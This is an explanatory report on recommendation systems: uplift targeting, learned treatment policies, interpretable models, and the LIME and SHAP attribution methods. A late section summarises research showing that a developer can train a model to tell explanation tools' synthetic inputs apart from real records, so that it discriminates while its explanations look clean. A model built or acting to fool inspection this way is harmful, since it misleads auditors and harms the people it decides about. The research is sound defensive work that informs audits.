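Sending messages to the students who seemed to need them most would have been considerably worse than choosing students at random. Athey and colleagues think that a text message works best on people who are already close to applying, and the simpler model is built on that idea. It predicts each student's chance of applying without a message, then estimates the effect of a message by multiplying everyone's odds (the chance of applying divided by the chance of not applying) by the same factor. With a factor of 1.3, for example, a student's chance rises from 50 per cent to 56.5 per cent, or from 5 per cent to only 6.4 per cent. Students with a middling chance of applying therefore get messages first.

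The confidence intervals of the two uplift estimates overlap (60 to 77 per cent and 67 to 84 per cent), but the simpler model's result is a reason not to assume that complicated models do better. Targeting the students most likely to apply, the reverse of risk targeting, also did well, and it beat the causal forest when the university could reach a large share of students. Targeting either the most or the least likely applicants might have seemed sensible before the experiment showed which was right.

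Risk targeting has had mixed results in other trials. In *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, a large telecommunications provider randomly chose which likely churners to put on a call list, and being on the list cut their churn by 1.9 percentage points from a baseline of 17.2 per cent. The result does not show whether calling other customers would have helped more. By contrast, *Segment Discovery* (2024) reports that a message encouraging customers to learn about a company's services had little effect on those with high predicted retention, while those with low predicted retention tended to leave more often after receiving it.

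*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) examines five datasets from several fields and finds no consistent relationship between a person's risk and the effect of helping them, known as uplift. Yet targeting by predicted uplift had "at most mixed success" against targeting by risk. Targeting by uplift did better in simulations that ranked people by a direct measure of the effect on them instead of a prediction from their characteristics. Uplift is the right quantity to rank by, but a poor estimate of it may be no better than a good estimate of risk, and a firm that has never run a trial cannot tell whether its uplift estimate is good enough.

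### A ranking of groups and a promise to one person

A single-author preprint by Singh from April 2026 presents UpliftBench, which compares four estimation methods on a public dataset of 13.98 million customer records from the advertising company Criteo. The company had shown advertising to 85 per cent of the customers, and Singh finds that the assignment was close to random. An S-learner ranked the customers best. The 20 per cent with the highest predicted uplift accounted for 77.7 per cent of the extra outcomes that the advertising caused, 3.9 times as many as a random 20 per cent would have.

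The paper calls these outcomes "incremental conversions", but the model predicted website visits, and Singh leaves conversions for future work. About 4.7 per cent of customers visited the site and only 0.29 per cent converted. A salesperson who read "this customer will respond to advertising" would probably think it meant a purchase.

Singh also used a causal forest to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for each customer's predicted uplift, and the interval included zero for 98 per cent of customers. Part of this uncertainty comes from the smaller sample, since the forest ran on a subsample of about 280,000 records while the S-learner was trained on 11.2 million. Part also comes from the size of the effect, which averaged about 0.7 percentage points. An effect that small is hard to distinguish from noise for any one customer, though it can be detected when millions of customers are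 sorted and counted.

The paper labels the 1.9 per cent of customers whose intervals lie wholly above zero "confident persuadables". This label seems too strong. If the advertising had affected nobody, accurate 95 per cent intervals would still lie wholly above zero for about 2.5 per cent of customers by chance. Even a correct interval describes the average effect for people with the same 12 recorded features, not the effect on any one of them.

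A ranking by predicted effect is also easier to check than the predicted effect for one person. *Personalizing Marketplace Policies with Competing Objectives and Constrained Experiments* (2026) sorted job advertisements into tenths by predicted effect and compared the predictions with the effects measured in an experiment. The correlation was 0.95, with effects well above average in the top tenth and close to zero at the bottom. The same check is impossible for a single advertisement, because nobody can observe its outcome both with and without the treatment. In the student trials, too, Athey and colleagues found that the causal forest could separate groups with larger effects from groups with smaller ones but exaggerated the differences. A program that reported its estimate for one student as "this message will raise her chance by 12 points" would be giving a number that Athey and colleagues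 decline to take at face value.

In the retention example, the uplift among customers most like the woman on the agent's screen was between −0.01 and 0.09. Each percentage point of uplift is worth $4 and the call costs $8, so a call breaks even at two points. The net result per call is between a loss of $12 and a profit of $28, with a best estimate of an $8 profit.

Calling her is still reasonable. A firm that makes such calls to many kinds of customer can expect to benefit overall, because estimates that are too high for some kinds will be partly offset by estimates that are too low for others. The firm should expect a somewhat smaller benefit than estimated, since choosing the highest estimates favors those that are too high by chance. But "a call will make her more likely to stay" goes beyond the evidence. The trial supports something closer to "In our trial, 378 of 450 customers like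 her stayed when we called, compared with 360 of 450 when we didn't." An agent who reads that can also see how weak the evidence is, and can disregard it if the customer has mentioned that she is moving abroad.

The words "like her" also need care. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) studied repeated marketing experiments and attribute about 80 per cent of the gains from personalisation to customers' latent responsiveness, which their observable characteristics do not capture. In such a system, a rationale that listed her age, contract and recent bills would leave out most of what made the targeting work.

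### Treatment advice learned from hospital records

A wrong call costs the phone company $8. In medicine, the stakes are much higher and experiments are slower, so researchers have tried to learn treatment policies from patient records instead. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which software learns a sequence of actions that leads to the highest total reward. In *Beyond Prediction*, Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) describe the state as the patient's condition, including vital signs and laboratory results, and the action as a treatment. The reward may combine short-term improvement with survival.

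The best-known example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), Komorowski and colleagues trained a system on intensive-care records to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It chose among 25 combinations of doses for each four-hour period. They estimated that its policy was better on average than the doctors' decisions. In a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the system's recommendations.

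Patients whose doses matched the system's recommendations may have survived more often because of confounding, not because the doses helped. Doctors give the most aggressive treatment to the patients they are most worried about, and they don't record all their reasons for concern. If the system recommends doses similar to those doctors give patients who are recovering normally, patients who receive matching doses will survive more often even if the doses make no difference.

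The policy's value is also harder to estimate when treatment is a sequence of decisions. Off-policy evaluation gives extra weight to patients whose treatment matched the policy, and the weights multiply with each decision. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions and the doctor had a 50 per cent chance of choosing the same dose at each one. Only about one patient in 1,024 will match all the way through, and each of them will count 1,024 times. Out of 10,000 patients, about ten would determine the result. The phone company set the probabilities in its trial, but a hospital has to estimate them from the same records, and errors in those estimates multiply too.

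In their 2019 guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare, Gottesman and colleagues asked researchers to check whether the software had the information that doctors used, and how many patients effectively supported an estimate. Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the doses that the sepsis system recommended for individual patients and disputed that it had learned an optimal strategy.

Newer methods penalise or exclude treatments that are rare in the data, which makes wild recommendations less likely, but the data do not show why doctors acted as they did. Perera and colleagues, who reviewed 246 articles and are enthusiastic about the field, still ask whether a policy that beats doctors in retrospective simulations has found better decisions or is a complex imitation of flawed historical ones. They also list opaque models, secure integration with hospital systems and legal accountability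 among the obstacles to using such policies in practice.

A doctor who sees "reduce the vasopressor dose" on a screen will want to know whether the lower dose will help this patient. Patient records could at best support the statement "patients in a similar recorded condition survived more often on lower doses", and only if they include whatever led the doctors to choose those doses. A randomised trial could remove the need for that information, but its result would still be an average over patients.

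## Models a person can read directly

Several kinds of model are short enough to read, which could make it easier for a doctor or a retention agent to check a recommendation they doubt. What counts as readable varies between fields, but a readable model for data in tables usually has few terms. People can keep only about seven things in mind at once, as Rudin notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

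### Points, rules and curves

A point-scoring system adds up a few whole numbers. One of Rudin's examples estimates how likely someone leaving prison is to be arrested again within three years. Four conditions add a point each, including two or more prior arrests and an age at release of 18 to 24. An age of 40 or over subtracts a point. A fixed table converts the total into a probability, such as 11.9 per cent for a score of −1 and 50 per cent for 1. A man released at 22 with two prior arrests who meets neither of the other conditions scores 2, which corresponds to 73.1 per cent.

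Doctors have written hundreds of scores like this by hand, but here a program called RiskSLIM chose both the conditions and the points. It looks for the whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimise:

Average prediction error + λ × number of conditions used

The error term penalises the model for giving a low probability to what happened. The designer sets λ, which determines how much accuracy the program can lose to remove a condition.

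A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first match decides. Another program, CORELS, produced this one from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
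4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. A decision tree arranges similar conditions as branching questions.

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves. A widely used version is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which *InterpretML* (2019) defines as:

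g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a starting value and each f is the curve for one feature. For a yes-or-no outcome, g is usually the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. The following example for a phone customer is invented.

| Term | Contribution to the log-odds of leaving |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.4 |
| 21 days left on the contract | +0.9 |
| Data use down by half | +0.6 |
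| Six years as a customer | −0.5 |
| **Total** | **−0.4, a 40 per cent chance** |

The contributions add up exactly in log-odds, not in percentage points. A contribution of +0.9 raises this customer's risk from 21 to 40 per cent, but would raise a riskier customer's from 88 to 95 per cent. An EBM can also include terms for pairs of features, such as contract date and handset age.

### Trees that output an action

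All of these models end in a prediction, so the system still needs arbitration. A policy tree has an action at the end of each branch instead. The program that builds it looks for the tree with the highest value:

Value of a tree = average, over all customers, of the net value of the action the tree gives them

Suppose the phone company runs a trial in which it randomly chooses whether to call each customer, offer them a discount or leave them alone, then records what the customer was worth afterwards, minus the cost of the action. The program estimates an action's value in a branch by averaging the results of the customers in that branch who received it.

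Calling everyone turns out to be the best single policy, at $325 per customer. The program then tries different questions for the first split. Two of them give these averages:

| Group | Share of customers | Leave alone | Call | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In their first year | 50% | $260 | **$265** | $240 |
| Longer-standing | 50% | $380 | **$385** | $360 |
| Contract ends within 30 days | 40% | $290 | **$310** | $300 |
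| Contract runs longer | 60% | **$340** | $335 | $300 |

Splitting by time as a customer gains nothing because a call is the best action for both groups, so the value is still 0.5 × $265 + 0.5 × $385 = $325. Splitting by contract date gives 0.4 × $310 + 0.6 × $340 = $328, so the program chooses that split. A tree built to predict customers' value would probably have split by time as a customer first, because their value differs much more between those groups, but a policy tree gains from a split only if it changes what the company should do.

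The program can repeat this step inside each branch. Choosing one split at a time is fast, but it can miss a split that becomes useful only after a second one is added. For small trees, a program can compare every possible combination of splits instead. The company should then measure the chosen tree's value on customers whose results weren't used to build it.

The finished tree could be as short as "If the contract ends within 30 days, call; otherwise, leave the customer alone."

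Researchers sometimes apply the word "interpretable" to much larger models. In *Interpretable Multiple Treatment Revenue Uplift Modeling*, Gubela and Lessmann (2020) studied a European online bookseller that randomly offered visitors one of six coupons or none. They compared each coupon with no coupon using causal forests of 1,500 trees. The models are interpretable partly because each variable gets an importance score, based on how often the trees split on it. These scores show which variables the forest uses most overall, but they don't explain why a particular visitor got €15 off instead of 10 per cent.

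### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would itself be the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, the reader cannot tell whether a given case is among the other 10 per cent.

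An explanation can reproduce every output of a model and still misdescribe how the model calculates them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can approximate the scores of one that doesn't.

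She also gives practical reasons. A judge who can read the model will notice that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and can allow for that. Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistype 1 per cent of them, most forms will contain an error. The rule list above needs only age, sex and prior offences, and was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data.

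The argument is strongest against a second model used as a stand-in for the first, and weaker against narrower statements. For example, "With 90 days left on the contract, the system would not have recommended a call" can be true without reproducing the whole model. An explanation can also be useful without being perfect, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued.

Rudin's argument also depends on the stakes. It clearly applies to decisions in credit and medicine, but not clearly to the choice of which coupon to offer. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) names online advertising as one of the low-stakes uses for which the field originally developed.

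Rudin accepts that readable models take more work to build. Finding the best short model is a hard computational problem, and someone who knows the field has to decide what "readable" means in it. One of her collaborators spent months trying to construct a medical score by hand. But she argues that in a high-stakes setting, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. That argument is convincing for a hospital, but less so for a shop deciding which customers get a €10 discount.

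Text and images are another difficulty, because a short list of conditions on individual pixels would mean nothing. Rudin points to neural networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. These networks have been roughly as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. The similarities are part of the calculation, but a neural network computes them. The viewer can therefore see that two heads matched, but not why.

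### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

The most common objection to readable models is that they are less accurate, but researchers disagree about this. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) says that choosing a readable model typically reduces performance, and places explainable boosting machines (EBMs) between the simple models and the opaque ones. Rudin says it is a myth that the trade-off is necessary, at least for tables with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results led to larger improvements because they exposed errors in the data.

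*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, using the Elo rating system from chess. A 400-point lead means a model should win ten times for every loss. With tuning and a blend of several versions of each model, EBM scored 1292 and LightGBM, a popular form of boosted trees, scored 1532, so LightGBM should beat EBM on about 80 per cent of datasets. With default settings the two were almost level, at 1202 and 1206, so most of the gap comes from LightGBM gaining more from tuning and blending.

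However, a win can be very small. The next table shows AUC for some of the datasets closest to next-best-action work. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case (say, a customer who left) above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. TabPFNv2 is a newer tabular model that could run only on the smaller datasets.

| Dataset | EBM | LightGBM | TabPFNv2 | Linear model |
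|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.924 | 0.816 |
| Marketing campaign | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.919 | 0.905 |
| Insurance policies | 0.761 | 0.761 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Credit-card default | 0.784 | 0.785 | – | 0.745 |
| Bank marketing | 0.763 | 0.766 | – | 0.748 |
| Airline customer satisfaction | 0.986 | 0.995 | – | 0.965 |

On the churn data, EBM's lead over LightGBM is smaller than the variation between test runs. EBM does much worse on some technical problems. Its typical error in predicting aerofoil noise was 1.94, compared with 1.33 for CatBoost, another boosted-tree model, and 1.07 for TabPFNv2.

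*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) found an even smaller gap. On its 24 real datasets, the average AUC was 0.9080 for EBM, 0.9094 for LightGBM and 0.9079 for XGBoost, another kind of boosted trees. The paper's own models, designed to be more compact, scored 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points below those three across all 40 datasets. Some other additive models also fall short of EBM. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that additive models built from neural networks did only slightly better than classical ones, and sometimes worse.

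The newest tabular models perform much better than boosted trees. They train in advance on many tables, often artificial ones, then predict from the labelled examples in a new table without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a later version of the TabArena leaderboard with 99 entries, where the leader, Kumo-Tabular, has 1957 points and LightGBM has 1411. That gap implies that Kumo-Tabular beats LightGBM on about 96 per cent of datasets. The lead falls to about 260 points on the 98 classification datasets of a second benchmark, which also tests some models on data from a later period than their training data.

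*TabTune* (2025) estimates that these newer models typically beat boosted trees by two to four percentage points in ordinary accuracy, though the estimate comes from developers of software for using them. The gap between readable models and the best available ones has probably grown since Rudin wrote.

These comparisons are only indirect evidence for a next-best-action system, because they measure how well a model predicts an outcome, not how well it estimates uplift. Erickson and colleagues deliberately excluded datasets intended for causal inference.

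### The Rashomon effect

On the churn data, eleven methods had an AUC between 0.918 and 0.931 after tuning and blending. When models make similar predictions for different reasons, researchers call it the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set for a dataset contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen distance of the best.

Rudin uses this idea in a theory of why accurate, readable models might be common. A large number of models often fit a finite dataset about equally well, and a large, varied set is likely to include a simple one. The simple model may still be hard to find.

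The effect also makes it hard to speak of "the reason" for a prediction. Suppose customers who are about to leave usually cut both their data use and their phone calls. The phone company could build two equally accurate additive models, one that relies on data use and one that relies on calls. Both give a certain customer a 40 per cent chance of leaving. The first produces the rationale "His data use has halved", the second produces "He is making far fewer calls", and each rationale is completely faithful to its own model.

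"The reason" for a recommendation is therefore only the reason in the model the company happens to be using. If the company retrains that model next month on slightly different data, the agent may see a new reason for the same customer even though nothing about him has changed. Rudin doesn't consider this instability necessarily bad, because experts can choose the version that makes the most sense to them. A company could pick an equally accurate model that ignores postcodes. But that choice would then partly determine which reason the agent sees.

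### How a full system becomes unreadable

A readable model can have unreadable inputs. Suppose the company's points score adds two points when a customer's "engagement index" falls below 0.4. If a neural network computes the index from call recordings and browsing history, the agent can see that a low index added two points, but not what the customer did to lower it. Using a neural network's output as an input is a common way to bring text into a simple model.

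The model can also have too many terms for a person to read. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) tested additive models on datasets with 4,296 and 5,000 features. Among the additive models that used one curve per feature, versions limited to 500 features were the most accurate, while versions limited to 50 did worse than other additive models. Nobody can take in 500 curves at once, though a screen could show the few that contributed most for one customer. Terms for pairs of features add to the problem, since 20 features form 190 possible pairs.

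Even when people can read the predictive model, they may not be able to read the arbitration step that chooses between actions. If the phone company has a separate additive model for each of its three actions, with 20 features in each, a full comparison involves 60 curves. The system may then apply customer values from another model and a budget shared across thousands of customers. In LinkedIn's design, the last step learned from the clicks of sales staff. The phone company's agent could see exactly why the model put a customer's chance of leaving at 40 per cent without knowing why the system recommended a call over the discount.

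### What a readable model lets a system claim

An additive model allows an exact claim about the score. For the customer in the earlier example, the screen could show, "Our model gives him a 40 per cent chance of leaving, and the date his contract ends raised that estimate the most." This statement is true by construction if its numbers come from the model version and inputs that produced the score.

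A policy tree supports a claim about the choice of action, such as "We recommend a call because this customer's contract ends within 30 days. If it ran longer, we would recommend leaving him alone." This claim holds as long as no contact rule, budget limit or random draw changes the action afterwards.

Neither model shows that the call will help. An additive model's curve might show that customers who received more retention calls are more likely to leave, but only because agents call customers who are already angry. Seeing the curve may make it easier to conclude, mistakenly, that calls drive customers away.

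Shortening a model can make this problem worse. To estimate an effect from ordinary records, Zhang and colleagues suggest including every direct cause of the outcome and excluding anything the outcome affects. If a designer drops anger because it barely improves the prediction, the model may lose the one variable that would have corrected the comparison. A safer method is to estimate the value of each action using all the relevant variables, then fit a short policy tree to those estimates. The tree is readable, though the calculation that supports it may not be.

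The phone company's tree recommends calling customers near the end of their contracts because, in the trial, those who received a call were worth $310 on average and those who did not were worth $290. A tree built from the company's ordinary records would be just as easy to read, but it could recommend calling the wrong people.

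## Feature attributions computed after the prediction

If the phone company finds that a model nobody can read predicts better than a readable one, it can still show its agents feature attributions. Software usually computes these by changing the model's inputs and recording how the output changes. The two best-known methods are LIME and Shapley values.

### LIME

A model with hundreds of features may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a small model to that neighbourhood. For one phone customer it works like this:

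1. Make several thousand altered copies of his record. A common version for tables adds random noise to each value. (For text, the software deletes random words.)
2. Run the churn model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real record: weight = exp(−distance² ÷ width²).
4. Select a few important features and fit a linear model to them that minimises the sum of weight × (churn model's output − linear model's output)².

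The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. A copy whose distance equals the width gets a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away gets 0.02, so the width determines which copies count as nearby.

The choice of width can change the reason. Suppose the churn model gives a risk of 0.40 to customers with 30 days or fewer left on their contracts and 0.20 to everyone else. This customer has 21 days left. With a narrow width, nearly all the weight goes to copies with between 15 and 27 days left. These all score 0.40, so LIME estimates that the contract date has no effect. A wide width also gives substantial weight to copies beyond the 30-day line, so LIME estimates that a shorter remaining contract raises the risk. Each result is accurate over its own range, but the agent sees only one.

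LIME can be very useful for finding faults that a model's accuracy doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME attributed the prediction for one message to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group.

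Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the small model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. They consider the method fairly robust to random sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves several kinds of uncertainty that users should not ignore. A simple precaution is to run LIME several times and drop any reason that does not appear every time.

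### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses them as the basis for SHAP. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between a customer's prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction.

Suppose a churn model has a baseline prediction of 0.20. Knowing only that a customer has complained raises it to 0.30, knowing only that the customer's contract is ending raises it to 0.25, and knowing both raises it to 0.50. How much each feature adds depends on which one the software introduces first, so the method averages each feature's contribution over the possible orders.

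| Order | Added by the complaint | Added by the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint first | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Contract first | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.175** | **0.125** |

The two values add up to 0.30, which is exactly the distance from the baseline to the prediction. For any number of features, M, the formula is:

Shapley value of feature i = sum over all sets S of other features of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

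Here v(S) is the expected prediction given only the values of the features in S, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly those features come before feature i. With two features, each set has a weight of one half, as in the table.

The average divides credit among the features but does not predict what would happen if one of them changed. In the example, 15 points of the increase occur only when the complaint and the contract date coincide, and the average assigns half of them to each. An agent who reads that the complaint "accounts for 17.5 points" might expect the risk to be 17.5 points lower without it, but the model's prediction would fall by 25 points, from 0.50 to 0.25.

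Lundberg and Lee argue that this rule is the only attribution of its kind with three properties: the values add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets a value of zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes to give that feature a larger contribution. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee all three. With a particular set of weights, however, LIME's regression produces Shapley values. The resulting method, Kernel SHAP, needs fewer runs of the model than earlier ways of estimating them. A shortcut of this kind is necessary because 20 features form more than a million sets.

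A feature's attribution depends on the baseline as well as the formula. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the Shapley value is the feature's weight times the difference between the customer's value and the average. Suppose each year as a customer lowers the predicted risk of leaving by 0.02, and this customer has stayed for six years. If the average for all customers is four years, his tenure contributes −0.04. If the firm instead compares him with customers whose contracts end this month, who average eight years, his tenure contributes +0.04. The same tenure, in the same model, has changed from a reason to expect him to stay to a reason to expect him to leave. An agent who calls only people with expiring contracts would probably find the second comparison more useful, provided the screen shows which comparison is being used.

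### Which number the attribution explains

A next-best-action system calculates many numbers for each customer, and an attribution explains only one of them. Suppose the phone company scores two actions with these formulas:

Call = 0.50 + 0.30 × tenure + 0.10 × complaint

Discount = 0.45 + 0.30 × tenure + 0.02 × complaint

Tenure is 1 for a long-standing customer, and complaint is 1 for a customer who has recently complained. Both are 1 for the customer on the agent's screen and 0 for the baseline customer.

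| Number explained | Baseline | From tenure | From complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call's score | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Discount's score | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| Call's lead over the discount | 0.05 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Tenure is the largest contributor to the call's score, so a standard attribution would produce "Recommended because he is a long-standing customer". But tenure raises the discount's score by just as much, so it contributes nothing to the call's lead. The complaint contributes 0.08 of that lead. The other 0.05 comes from the constants in the two formulas, so the call would still have scored higher than the discount if he had never complained.

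The company can attribute the call's lead over the discount to individual features by subtracting the discount's Shapley values from the call's, as long as both use the same baseline. This works for complicated models too.

### Shapley values for a recommended step

A research group based mainly in Padua applied Shapley values to recommendations in business processes, such as closing a bank account. Padella, de Leoni and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Process Prescriptive Analytics*, start from a log of past cases. Their system finds the steps that have followed the same history before, predicts the result of taking each one, and recommends the step with the best prediction. It then calculates the Shapley values for the case twice, once as it stands and once with the recommended step added:

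Change for a feature = Shapley value before the step − Shapley value after the step

When the aim is to lower a cost, a delay or a risk, the screen shows the features whose contributions to the prediction fall most. In one example, a bank wants to avoid a piece of rework called a "pending liquidation request", which has a predicted probability of 91 per cent. The best step would reduce this to 42 per cent, but the employee chooses the second-best, which reduces it to 52 per cent, perhaps because the best one needs a computer system that is down for maintenance. The screen then shows, for example, that the unknown reason for closing the account added about 41 points to the probability before the chosen step and adds about 38 after it.

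The screen lists two other features. One had been adding 15 points and now adds nothing or lowers the prediction, and the other's contribution drops from 45 points to 11. The three falls total at least 52 points, but the prediction falls by only 39. Since Shapley values must add up to the prediction, the contributions of some other features must have risen. A display limited to the largest improvements leaves out these increases.

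Padella and colleagues write that an explanation should focus on factors that the recommended step mitigates much more than other actions would. However, their formula compares the recommended step with the situation before any step is taken, not with the runner-up. If every step reduced the influence of the unknown closure reason equally, that feature could top the list without having affected the ranking, as tenure did in the phone company's scores. Subtracting the runner-up's Shapley values would fix this.

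In the bank's records, the rework occurred in 34 per cent of cases where staff had taken the step the system would recommend, and in 96 per cent of the others. At Volvo Belgium, total time for handling incidents was 9.4 per cent lower. Employees had chosen the steps themselves, so the differences may partly reflect which cases they considered easy. The comparisons also test the recommendations, not the explanations. Padella and colleagues leave a study with real users to future work, and call it an intuition that the explanations would increase trust.

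### From an attribution to a sales script

Chomiak and Miktus (2021) give an example of how an attribution can turn into advice in *Harnessing value from data science in business*. A bank's call centre sells life insurance, and a model predicts how much a marketing call will increase each customer's chance of buying. For one 31-year-old customer, SHAP attributes the high predicted uplift mainly to his age, his sex and his having one child. His income and his spending on digital media reduce it. Chomiak and Miktus suggest that because age is "the main driver", a script about entering a new stage in life may work best.

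The example is hypothetical and hedged with a "perhaps". It also has the advantage of explaining uplift, not just the chance of a purchase. But the attribution shows only that the man's age, 31, raises the effect the model predicts for him. It does not show why people of that age respond. They might be thinking about a new baby, which would favour the new script, but the reason might instead be that premiums are low at that age or that they are more likely to answer the phone, and neither of those would favour it.

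The bank also estimated the uplift only from calls that used its existing script. A different script could work better or worse with 31-year-olds, but the model has no data on it. To find out, the bank would have to assign the two scripts at random. Until then, the bank could accurately tell the agent, "Our model predicts that a call will have more effect than usual on this customer, mainly because of his age", but she wouldn't know from this what to talk about.

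### Correlated features and artificial customers

Both methods rely on inputs the software makes up, which causes problems when features are correlated. Suppose half of the phone company's customers have cut both their data use and their calls, and the other half have cut neither. The churn model's prediction depends only on data use. It gives a risk of 0.40 if data use has fallen and 0.20 if it has not, so the average risk is 0.30.

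For a customer who has cut both, there are two ways to calculate v(S) when data use is unknown:

- **Using similar customers.** Everyone who makes fewer calls also uses less data, so knowing about the calls is enough to raise the expected prediction to 0.40. The average over orderings gives 0.05 to data use and 0.05 to calls, even though the model ignores calls.
- **Using all customers.** The software fills in data use from anyone, whatever their calls. Data use gets the full 0.10 and calls get nothing, which is correct. But the software has to run the model on customers who make fewer calls and use as much data as ever, and no such customers exist.

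Running the model on impossible customers does no harm here because the model is simple. A complicated model may give strange outputs for combinations of features absent from its training data, and these outputs would go into the explanation. SHAP's definition uses similar customers, but the software often uses all customers as an approximation, which assumes that the features are independent. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers, by Merrick and Taly and by Janzing and colleagues, which found that the similar-customer version can give large values to completely irrelevant features.

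*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a single group of correlated features is enough to make standard attributions fail, even for extremely simple functions. It instead gives one number to a group of features. In the phone example, "He is using his phone less" would get 0.10 under either calculation. The agent could no longer tell data use from calls, but she probably doesn't need to.

### Models built to mislead the explanation

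Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer could exploit the artificial inputs. They plotted real records from the COMPAS data beside LIME's altered copies, and the two sets looked clearly different. A developer can therefore train a model to tell them apart, so that it discriminates against real people but makes unbiased predictions on the explanation tool's inputs.

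"Fooling LIME and SHAP" describes models built to decide purely on race or gender, and tests them on data about reoffending, crime in US communities and German credit applicants. The explanations from LIME and SHAP hid this reliance. If a bank buys a credit model from a vendor, an attribution that doesn't mention gender is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it.

*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks and uses the COMPAS results of Slack and colleagues as its reference. A buyer can also compare the model's decisions for different groups in real records, which avoids artificial inputs. This comparison would have exposed these models immediately, though a subtler bias would be harder to find. In the COMPAS experiment, the model was designed to give every African-American defendant one answer and everyone else the other.

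### When two methods give different reasons

Different methods often give different reasons for the same prediction, even when the model was not built to deceive. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to understand a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

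Krishna and colleagues measure how far two explanations agree by comparing their top features. Suppose LIME's top three are contract date, data use and complaints, in that order, and SHAP's are contract date, tenure and data use. They share two of the three, so their "feature agreement" is two thirds. Only contract date has the same position in both lists, so their "rank agreement" is one third.

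They then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four that use the gradient, the slope of the model's output as an input changes. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, which has 20 features compared with seven in COMPAS. It was also similar or stronger for neural networks compared with logistic regression, a simpler model. Disagreement was worse for text, where most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both used the same patches of pixels.

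Two methods can disagree and both be correct. In the tenure example, each extra year lowers the risk by 0.02, so a method that reports slopes gives tenure a negative value. The Shapley value is +0.04 if the customer is compared with others who have stayed longer. The slope measures the effect of one more year, while the Shapley value measures the effect of the customer's tenure relative to the comparison group. The conflict over bankruptcy could have arisen in the same way.

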